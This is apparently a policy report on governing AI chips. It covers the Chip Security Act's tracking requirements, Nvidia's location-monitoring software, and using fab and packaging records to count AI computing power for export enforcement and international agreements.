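The US military has faced the same problem for years, because it needs small numbers of very reliable chips and commercial fabs make the best ones. A working group of NDIA, the American defence industry association, examined whether technical checks could make commercial fabs trustworthy enough for sensitive programmes, and recommended a new review process to approve such fabs for selected military chips.

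## Which laws could require tracking or control features, and on which chips?

No American statute yet requires AI chips to have a tracking or control feature. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in the House in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. Its supporters have rewritten it several times. In June 2026 Huizenga submitted one version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

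### Covered chips and accepted mechanisms

The June version covers the AI chips on BIS's control list under entry 3A090, the computers that contain them, and similar products under related entries. Commerce would have to keep the definition to products designed or marketed for data centres. The definition excludes central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic. Nvidia's Blackwell would therefore need a mechanism, but Intel's Clearwater Forest server processor would not.

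Within a year of the law's enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country Commerce names. Despite the term, it doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
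- periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks using timed replies to a trusted server
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor might therefore comply by signing a statement, while a Malaysian competitor nearby has to run location software. A company that relies on its own statements must keep the chips under continuous, secure control, including during repair and disposal.

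The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The record would also serve as the register of chips that location checks need. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI.

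### What changed between May 2025 and March 2026

Huizenga's original *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House was stricter than the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification for every covered chip sent abroad | Any accepted mechanism, including site audits |
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | One year |
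| What companies must report | Credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or been tampered with | Any failure to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, and evidence of tampering |
| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them within two years of the study | Commerce may require them within two years of the study |
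| Record of locations and users | Optional | Optional |

Rehman points out that under the March version, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after enactment. Commerce could also decide never to require them.

The March version broadened the reporting duty in one respect. Under the May 2025 version, a company had to report only what it happened to learn. The March version would also make it report a chip that stops replying, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This matters because a smuggler's obvious first step is to turn the software off. The June version then weakened the duty by changing the text on Commerce's final rule, which "may include" a reporting requirement where the March version says it "includes" one.

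The original bill also required Commerce to study ways to verify what work a chip is doing and to change how illegally acquired chips function. That study could have led to compulsory metering or usage licences. The June version doesn't mention either method and is mainly about tracking. It says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Similar wording first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft that also introduced the site audits.

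Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga acknowledges that the bill benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, still describes the bill there as "implementing location verification", although location verification was by then only one of several options.

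### The bill's progress in Congress

The committee approved the March version 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes.

A package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, and a motion to begin considering the Senate bill failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). *Tech* attributed the Senate vote to Democratic opposition to the Iran war and to the bill's cost.

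By November the Senate version included the act, but the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Lawmakers were also circulating revised wording, as Lau and colleagues report, so the final requirements may differ from the June version. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members were then still trying to get the measures into the final defence bill.

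If Congress leaves the act out, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January. It may then pass the Senate more easily. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who wants stricter export controls, will take over the Banking Committee, which handles such legislation.

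### A duty that applies only abroad

The act would apply when someone exports a covered chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. These terms come from existing export law, so the requirement would reach chips made in Taiwan through the FDPR. A B200 sold to a data centre in Osaka would need a mechanism whether it was made in Hsinchu or Phoenix, so the government wouldn't need a domestic fab to impose the requirement.

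The June version expressly excludes covered products in the United States, so Nvidia could supply an American AI developer without any mechanism. The exclusion also leaves a gap in export enforcement, because a smuggler could buy servers in Texas and ship them to China. Nvidia might put the same firmware in all its chips to avoid maintaining two versions, but an American buyer would have no duty to turn on the location checks.

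Companies that only make chips are exempt from the mechanism requirements too. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary would not have to add tracking, but Intel would if it designed and exported a data-centre accelerator. The exemption makes practical sense because a bare die being shipped to a packaging plant can't respond to a location check.

But a foundry might still have to provide information. The July 2025 redraft exempted foundries from every requirement in the act, whereas the June 2026 version exempts them only from the mechanism requirements, so Commerce could ask TSMC for information about exported chips. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), supports a similar reading of the March version. It says that companies involved in production would have to provide information on request, even if they don't need an export licence, and that they would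 probably have it readily available.

The Commerce Department could put the same questions to TSMC in Phoenix and in Hsinchu. If the company refused to answer, a federal court could compel it more easily in Phoenix, so a domestic fab would slightly increase the government's ability to get answers.

### Other legal routes

BIS can already require tracking on some exports without a new law, by attaching conditions to export licences. In January 2026, it used such a condition to require laboratory tests for H200s bound for China. It could require location software for the next licensed shipment to Malaysia in the same way. CBO didn't count new licence conditions as a mandate on private companies, because exporters can't presume that BIS will approve their applications.

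This works only when a shipment needs a licence. A Japanese data centre without large Chinese customers can buy B200s without one, so BIS cannot attach a condition to the sale. BIS could change that by requiring licences worldwide, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, and exempting chips with location checks. That would probably let it do most of what the Chip Security Act proposes, without a new statute. The act would mainly add an obligation for Commerce to impose the requirement, which a later administration couldn't simply repeal as the Trump administration did the Diffusion Rule.

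The government can also set conditions on the chips it buys. Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act bans federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or from the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, among others. A rule proposed in February 2026 would apply this ban even to very small purchases and ordinary commercial products, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*. Section 5949 doesn't require chips to have any particular features, but an agency could require tracking or metering in its own contracts for AI chips.

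A purchasing rule could cover chips used in the United States, whichever country they came from. But most AI chips go to private companies, and a supplier could sell compliant chips to the government and other chips to everyone else. Section 5949 is similarly limited, since it generally doesn't stop federal contractors from using the banned chips in the rest of their business.

Congress would need to pass a new law to require a feature on all AI chips sold in the United States. Federal car safety law is a possible model. It prohibits anyone from making, selling or importing a new car that doesn't meet federal standards, but exempts cars made only for export. A similar law for chips would cover the domestic sales that the Chip Security Act leaves out. For example, it could require a tamper-evident meter on every accelerator sold to an American data centre.

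Such a law would cover imports, so it wouldn't need a domestic fab. A standard that applied only to American-made chips would need one, but designers could avoid it by ordering from fabs abroad. They could avoid a licensing law for American fabs the same way. Subsidy agreements could also require features, but only from companies that accept the money.

| Route | Legal position in early December 2026 | Chips it could cover | Needs a domestic fab? |
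|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence conditions | BIS already has the power | Chips that need an export licence | No |
| Chip Security Act | Congress hasn't enacted it | Data-centre AI chips exported or transferred abroad | No |
| Government purchasing rules | Agencies can set contract terms | Chips the government buys | No |
| Standard for domestic sales and imports | Needs a new statute | AI chips sold in the United States | No |
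| Standard for domestic manufacture | Needs a new statute | AI chips made in the United States | Yes |

### What Nvidia requires without a law

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Data centre operators install a small open-source program on their servers to collect information about the chips' location, condition and use. The program works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia can't use the software to disable a chip, as Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

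The software was entirely optional until early November 2026, when Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to be official partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Companies that refuse could lose Nvidia's public endorsement and the preferred access to its chips that partners get.

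Under the broader requirement of 30 November, specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement begins, which chip generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

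Reports also leave unclear how much Nvidia can see. TecnoAndroid says the program sends its data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), Bloomberg reported that by default customers don't have to share their chips' location with Nvidia or the US government. Both could be true if Nvidia stores the data but lets each customer control its own account.

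Nvidia has taken some steps that don't depend on software. Infobae reports that this year it removed half of the Asian companies it had preapproved to buy chips, and asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing power to Chinese companies. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

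Together these measures resemble the location checks and audits in the Chip Security Act. But Nvidia can change its terms at any time, and it announced the November requirement days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions from Congress about export controls. The announcement also covered only one kind of customer, while the act would apply to all foreign buyers of covered chips and to other designers such as AMD. Breaking the act's rules would carry the same penalties as other export violations.

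### The dispute over cost and trust

The later versions of the bill also accept stock checks, which companies have done for centuries, and this partly answers the Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that the requirements are untested. But stock checks may be easier to cheat. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. A company that had sold some of its servers could also borrow replacements for the day. Auditors could catch the substitution by checking serial numbers or cryptographic keys, if Commerce requires them to.

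The direct cost to the government looks small. CBO estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing about $12 million through 2031, to write the rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. If location checks produced thousands of alerts a year, ten people would struggle to investigate them.

Opponents worry more about losing foreign customers. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman compares the act and two other chip bills to a measure he voted for in 1998. That measure put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts, which the rules didn't cover. Congress loosened the restrictions in 2013.

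The comparison is useful but imperfect for AI chips. A European satellite maker could escape the American rules by replacing some components, but a European chip designer would find them much harder to escape, because the FDPR covers its chips if TSMC makes them with American equipment.

Huawei is a more realistic alternative supplier. According to the Townhall article, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But these sales are weak evidence about the effect of tracking, since American export bans and Beijing's restrictions already kept most of Nvidia's best chips out of China. Sales in countries such as Malaysia, where buyers can choose between the two companies, would be a better test. The June version also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and Commerce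 meets several other conditions. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

Some buyers may distrust any chip that an American company or agency can monitor. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker accelerator designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The sponsors can point to the bill's wording, drafted about two weeks before the summons, that the act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch. But the wording doesn't forbid one, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact, so a cautious foreign buyer may not find it very reassuring.

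Supporters reply that verification could lead to more exports, because Washington could safely approve larger shipments if it knew where the chips were. This argument appears in the original bill's opening section. The June version requires Commerce to include any recommendations for relaxing export controls in its reports to Congress, but doesn't require it to relax any. CBO expects the March version to increase the number of licences that BIS denies. Unless Commerce changes its rules, a Malaysian cloud company will still need the licence that BIS introduced in November 2026, even if it agrees to report the location of every chip.

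## Can a fab's production records show how much AI computing power exists?

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a register of exported chips, but it could list only the chips that companies report. To detect unreported chips, the government needs a separate count of how many exist. The earliest place to count them is the fab, before the dies become processors that someone can sell or smuggle.

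### What a fab records

Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps on hundreds of machines. When a batch fails, engineers need to find which machine caused the fault, so a fab's software tracks every wafer from start to finish.

An order for Nvidia's H100 would leave several kinds of records. The fab starts wafers in lots of up to 25 and records the date, product and customer. Each wafer is engraved with a unique number. As a lot moves through production, the fab's software logs every machine it goes to and what each machine did.

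The lithography machines also log which mask they use and how many times. Each set of masks belongs to one chip design, so the log gives a count of that design's wafers even if someone has entered the wrong product code. According to the technical blog youngju.dev (2026), the H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres. This is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, so each exposure prints a single die.

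After fabrication, the test machine produces a map of the wafer with a grade for each die. Shipping records then show where the wafers or dies went.

| Record | What officials could learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | How many wafers of each product the fab began | Wafers that later broke or failed |
| Lot histories | Which wafers were finished, and when | How powerful the chips are |
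| Mask use | How often the fab printed a design | Which dies work |
| Test maps | How many dies passed, and in which grade | What the grades mean, unless the designer explains its test program |
| Shipments | Who received the wafers or dies, and when | Later owners and locations |

Someone could falsify one of these records fairly easily, but to hide 100 wafers, a manager would have to change the records of wafer starts, the lot histories and the mask logs so that they still agreed with each other and with the fab's purchases of blank wafers.

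### Which records the government can demand

No American agency has a general right to know how many AI chips a fab makes, but BIS can demand records that bear on export controls. TSMC has so far sent AI dies from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, and each of those shipments is an export, so BIS can ask how many dies went to whom. Exporters must keep such records for five years. But BIS would struggle to get lot histories for chips that never leave the country.

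Two other laws let the government collect production figures. Under one, the Census Bureau can require manufacturers to report their output, but only for statistics, and it can't pass a company's answers to regulators. The other, the Defense Production Act, lets the government require companies to answer industry surveys.

The Commerce Department came close to using that second power in 2021, when a chip shortage was shutting down car factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021) gave chipmakers and their customers until 8 November to answer questions. These covered key customers, production capacity and inventories, according to Windows Central's *Chipmakers share data with U.S. government to combat global chip shortage* (2021). Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies didn't answer, she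 would have no choice but to compel them.

Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea resisted the Biden administration's request for supply chain data, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). But Intel, Infineon and SK Hynix had signalled by October that they would cooperate, according to Reuters' *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request* (2021). TSMC met the deadline but said it had disclosed no confidential information about its customers, Taipei Times (2021) reported. The US Department of Commerce (2022) received more than 150 responses, including one from nearly every major chipmaker. It published summary figures, such as a rise of up to 17% in buyers' median demand since 2019.

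The US government therefore got some production data from a foreign foundry that had no working fab for advanced chips in the United States. But TSMC withheld the customer information, which a government would need to tell AI dies from phone dies. The companies also reported their own figures, and nobody inspected a fab to check them. A US court could enforce a demand for the underlying records from a fab in Phoenix, but the government would probably need a new statute to demand a full count of AI chips.

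### From wafers to computing power

With the right records, the calculation is short:

computing power = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × performance per die

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer depends on the wafer's diameter (d) and the area of a die (S). Engineers commonly use this approximation:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

The number of whole dies on a wafer is about the wafer's area divided by the area of one die, minus the dies that the edge cuts off. For a 300 mm wafer and an H100 die of 814 square millimetres, that is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 whole dies.

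If 60% of the dies on each wafer work, each wafer gives 38 good dies and 10,000 wafers give about 380,000. An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so these dies could provide about 6 billion TPP.

If the fab fails to declare 1% of its dies, about 3,800 are missing from the count, which is the output of 100 wafers, or four full lots. As finished H100s, they would have a combined TPP of about 60 million, five times the November 2026 threshold for foreign data centres with Chinese customers.

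Yield has a large effect on the total. In a simple model that youngju.dev gives, defects fall on the wafer at random and the yield shrinks exponentially as the die gets larger:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

The table applies the model to 10,000 wafers of H100 dies.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield | Good dies | Computing power (billion TPP) |
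|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 44% | 280,000 | 4.4 |
| 0.085 | 50% | 315,000 | 5.0 |
| 0.063 | 60% | 380,000 | 6.0 |
| 0.044 | 70% | 440,000 | 7.0 |
| 0.020 | 85% | 535,000 | 8.5 |

Yields for advanced processes are typically between 50% and 85%, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Someone who knows only the number of wafers could therefore misjudge the number of working dies by more than 200,000. An error of 0.6 percentage points in the estimated yield is enough to hide the 3,800 undeclared dies.

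### Why the count can go wrong

Foundries and designers keep yields secret because yields affect prices and reveal how well a process works. Old figures are also poor estimates of current yields. A chart on the industry forum SemiWiki shows that TSMC's defect rates fall as production of a new process increases, at different speeds for different processes. Officials with access to the test maps wouldn't need to estimate the yield, because they could count the dies that passed.

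Inspectors would still need to know what it means for a die to have "passed". Nvidia's chips have spare circuits, so a die with defects can still be sold as an H100. Nvidia also used the same die for the H20, its weaker chip for China, which has a TPP of only about 2,400. Two identical wafers can therefore produce very different amounts of computing power. A die that fails as an H100 might also work as a lesser chip, so inspectors would have to track rejected dies. A dishonest fab could record good dies as scrap and sell them.

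Some good dies go into storage. Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters figure that Epoch AI uses. The US restrictions of April 2025 left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it couldn't sell. Fab records would count all these chips, though none of them was running a model. Even chips that sell quickly take at least about ten weeks to reach their buyers after the fab finishes the wafer.

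A fab's total wafer output is a poor measure of AI computing power, because fabs use the same production lines for phone and laptop chips. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon combined use for AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculates that these four designers used about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. Using a somewhat different method, it puts their share of world production at about 12%. Two percentage points of the world's advanced wafers is nearly 70,000 wafers, enough for about 2.6 million H100-sized dies. For a more precise estimate, a government would need the records for each product or mask set.

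A good die is also useless as an accelerator until someone packages it with memory. The four designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and about 87% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging. Memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips much more than wafers did. If a fab makes a million good dies but there is memory for only 800,000, an estimate of new computing power based on its records will be 25% too high. Packaging also ruins some dies, typically 1% to 5% with the older version of TSMC's method.

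Finally, records of new production don't cover the chips already in use. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Old fab records could help reconstruct how many chips were made, but they wouldn't show where those chips are now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. A fab's records would have shown all of these chips as ordinary lawful production.

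### What outsiders can estimate from sales

Researchers without access to any fab estimate the number of chips from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits each quarter's AI hardware revenue among the different chips, then divides each chip's share by its estimated price.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, which is respectable for an estimate based on prices that Nvidia doesn't publish.

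Most of the estimates have a wider margin. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90% range is about twice the bottom. The figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain, because Amazon uses the chips itself and discloses little. Epoch AI also estimates TSMC's wafer output from its revenue. For 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, its quarterly estimates were 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

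These estimates are good enough to show how fast computing power is growing, but far too rough to reveal that a few thousand dies are missing. They can also omit an entire customer. The two to three million dies that TSMC made for Sophgo would not have appeared in the AI revenue of any company that Epoch AI tracks. TSMC's mask logs would have included all of them, but would not have shown that they were for Huawei.

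The US government can already get better figures than outsiders without a domestic fab. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all American, and they know how many dies they ordered, how many passed testing and how many processors they sold. If Congress required them to report this, the government could count most of the world's new AI chips, wherever TSMC made them. A domestic fab's records would let the government check those reports and would also cover orders from foreign designers and front companies, but only for wafers made in the United States.

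### How much American records would cover

Nobody publishes the American share of AI die production, but a rough calculation is possible.

Epoch AI's figure of 12% implies that the four largest designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. Industry figures that Epoch AI collects for TSMC's year-end packaging capacity imply that average capacity grew by about 58% from 2025 to 2026. If wafer use grew at the same rate, AI chips took about 630,000 wafers in 2026, or 52,500 a month.

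In the United States, only TSMC's first Arizona fab counts. An analyst cited by Wccftech put its output at 15,000 wafers a month and expected it to peak at 24,000. TSMC's website says only that the Arizona site will produce tens of thousands a month. TSMC doesn't say how many of these wafers carry AI dies, so the table shows results for several possible shares.

| Share of Arizona wafers with AI dies | Coverage at 15,000 wafers a month | Coverage at 24,000 wafers a month |
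|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 25% | 7% | 11% |
| 50% | 14% | 23% |
| 100% | 29% | 46% |

Apple and other companies also use the fab, so a share between a quarter and a half seems more plausible than either extreme. American records would then cover between 7% and 23% of the wafers that went into new AI chips in 2026. They would probably cover a slightly smaller share of new computing power, because newer 3-nanometre dies provide more computing power per wafer and Arizona won't make them until the second half of 2027. That share may fall further before then, since SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to use more 3-nanometre wafers than Apple by the end of that year.

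Taiwanese records would cover most of the remainder. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, and nearly all of that capacity is in Taiwan. Taiwan's government could therefore count most of the world's new AI dies by asking one company, but American officials would need Taiwan's consent to do the same.

South Korean fabs make few AI dies, but SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could use their records as a second count of AI chips. A B200 uses eight memory stacks, for example, so a million stacks are enough for at most 125,000 B200s. If Nvidia declared 100,000, inspectors could ask what happened to the other 200,000 stacks. This check is useful because AI chips use nearly all of this memory but only a small share of advanced wafers.

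Chinese records would add less to the total. The 572,000 accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped in the first half of 2026 would contain about 1.1 million dies, at two dies each. By the formula above, half of the year's 630,000 wafers would give about 12 million good dies for other companies' chips, most of them considerably more powerful than Huawei's. Chinese fabs therefore probably provided well under a tenth of new computing power. But an independent count would be most informative in China, because American designers can't report on production there and American agents can't inspect it. Even complete records from SMIC would leave out the dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo.

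### Production monitoring in proposed AI agreements

No country can count all the chips alone, so researchers have proposed that governments do it together. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out much of the basic design. He wanted governments to be able to verify each other's promises about training large AI models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips for signs of forbidden training. This works only if the inspectors know how many chips the owner has, so he proposed a directory of every AI chip and its owner.

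The directory would begin at the fab, where an international group of governments would monitor the production lines. The world had fewer than two dozen lines for processes of 14 nanometres and below. Each wafer would then travel to the packaging plant under a chain of custody, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a finished chip reached its buyer, the group would enter the chip's unique number in the directory, and the owner would have to report any resale or damage.

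Shavit based part of this on Mauricio Baker's work on nuclear inspections, which suggested methods such as continuous video of key machines. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker describes an agreement under which states would also declare the machines that make AI chips. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because inspectors can count wafers and dies. A plant that reprocesses spent fuel handles plutonium dissolved in liquid, and even careful measurements leave an uncertainty of around 1%. But a die is much easier to hide than a fuel rod, and radiation detectors can't detect it.

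In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that tracking chips from the fab is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, but they have low confidence in most of their ratings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors at fabs could check the type of chip as well as the number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes surprise audits, in which inspectors compare the fab's output logs with customs papers and large cloud companies' purchases.

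The strictest proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's council could limit the world's annual production. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex, because it is hard to tell what a chip can do by looking at it.

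*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six of them include some form of production tracking, but only three include inspections of fabs: Scher and Thiergart's report, the 2024 paper on verification methods and a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues. A proposal without inspections has to rely on what fabs report, and a fab could hide four lots by leaving them out of its reports.

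Koopmanschap and Barten expect production tracking to work with today's supply chain because so few companies make advanced dies, memory and lithography machines. They consider only whether it is technically possible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty questions. Those questions would probably be difficult, since companies and lawmakers in Taiwan and South Korea objected to a voluntary questionnaire from an ally in 2021. A small percentage of undeclared production also matters more across the whole industry. One per cent of 630,000 wafers is enough for about 240,000 H100-sized dies, more than developers need to train a very large model.

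None of the proposals can use production records to find chips bought before monitoring began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Researchers using public sources could match only about 15% of the chips to specific data centres. Satellite imagery reliably reveals data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Shavit accepts that these older chips set a lower limit on what his system could detect, because someone could train a model on them without using any chip in the directory. He expects the limit to matter less as the old chips fall behind new ones.

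## What control is lost when chips are packaged abroad?

*NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported in July that TSMC was making dies in Arizona for the GB300, an improved Blackwell, and flying them to Taiwan for packaging. An unpackaged die can't run a model because it has only a small working memory and no way to connect to a server. In KJZZ's *Semiconductor growth like Amkor expansion is 'transformative' for Phoenix, expert says* (2026), Kyle Squires, dean of engineering at Arizona State University, compares the chip to an engine and packaging to building the car around it.

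American officials can search the Phoenix fab and hold its wafers, but the dies become AI processors on the other side of the Pacific.

### How TSMC joins dies to memory

Each of a B200's eight memory stacks has 1,024 data connections, so more than 8,000 wires have to run between the memory and the dies. The wires on an ordinary circuit board are far too coarse for this. TSMC therefore places the dies and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring. It calls the process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

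In the original version, which Nvidia used for the H100, TSMC makes the interposers on a separate silicon wafer. It prints copper wiring on the surface and fills tiny vertical holes with copper to carry power and signals through the silicon. Machines then place the working dies and the memory stacks on this wafer, on solder bumps a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, and heat melts the bumps to form joints. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer to expose the copper in the holes, and saws the wafer into modules.

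After this "chip on wafer" step, TSMC mounts each module on a substrate, a small, multilayer circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server board. It then adds a lid to carry away heat, and a test machine runs the finished processor. Blackwell uses a newer version of this process, in which most of the interposer is resin and small silicon bridges provide the densest wiring.

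Packaging capacity is scarce partly because the interposers are so big. A Blackwell processor's interposer covers 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the area of the largest die a lithography machine can print, so only about 15 fit on a 300 mm wafer. At a 60% yield, a wafer of Blackwell dies gives about 38 good dies, enough for 19 processors. Each wafer from the fab therefore needs more than one wafer of interposers.

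Mistakes are also expensive. If one of the ten parts on a Blackwell interposer fails to bond, TSMC may have to throw away the other nine, including memory that can cost more than the dies. TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). A ten-part package reaches that yield only if each part bonds successfully about 99.8% of the time. A new plant would struggle to match this quickly, and the four largest designers already use most of TSMC's capacity.

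### Packaging plants in the United States

None of the new packaging plants in Arizona was due to be working by the end of 2026.

| Plant | Planned or current work | Timetable | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Arizona, phase 1 | Advanced packaging and testing | Building finished by mid-2027, production from early 2028 | 33,000 m² of cleanroom |
| Amkor, Arizona, phase 2 | More of the same | Construction from 2027 to the end of 2029 | 60,000 m² of cleanroom |
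| TSMC, Arizona, first plant | CoWoS and stacking of dies | By 2029 | None |
| TSMC, Arizona, second plant | CoWoS and stacking of dies | No date | None |
| SPIL, Arizona | Advanced packaging | No date | None |
| Intel, New Mexico | Intel's own types of advanced packaging | Running since January 2024 | None |

Amkor is an American chip-packaging company with most of its plants in Asia. In September 2026, it announced that customers had already committed to more capacity than phase 1 of its Arizona plant would provide, and it raised its planned investment to about $12 billion. Nvidia is paying $1.5 billion in advance for packaging and testing there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). These commitments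 make it likely that the plant will open and package AI processors. But Amkor publishes the plant's floor space, and a government can't work out from that how many processors to expect.

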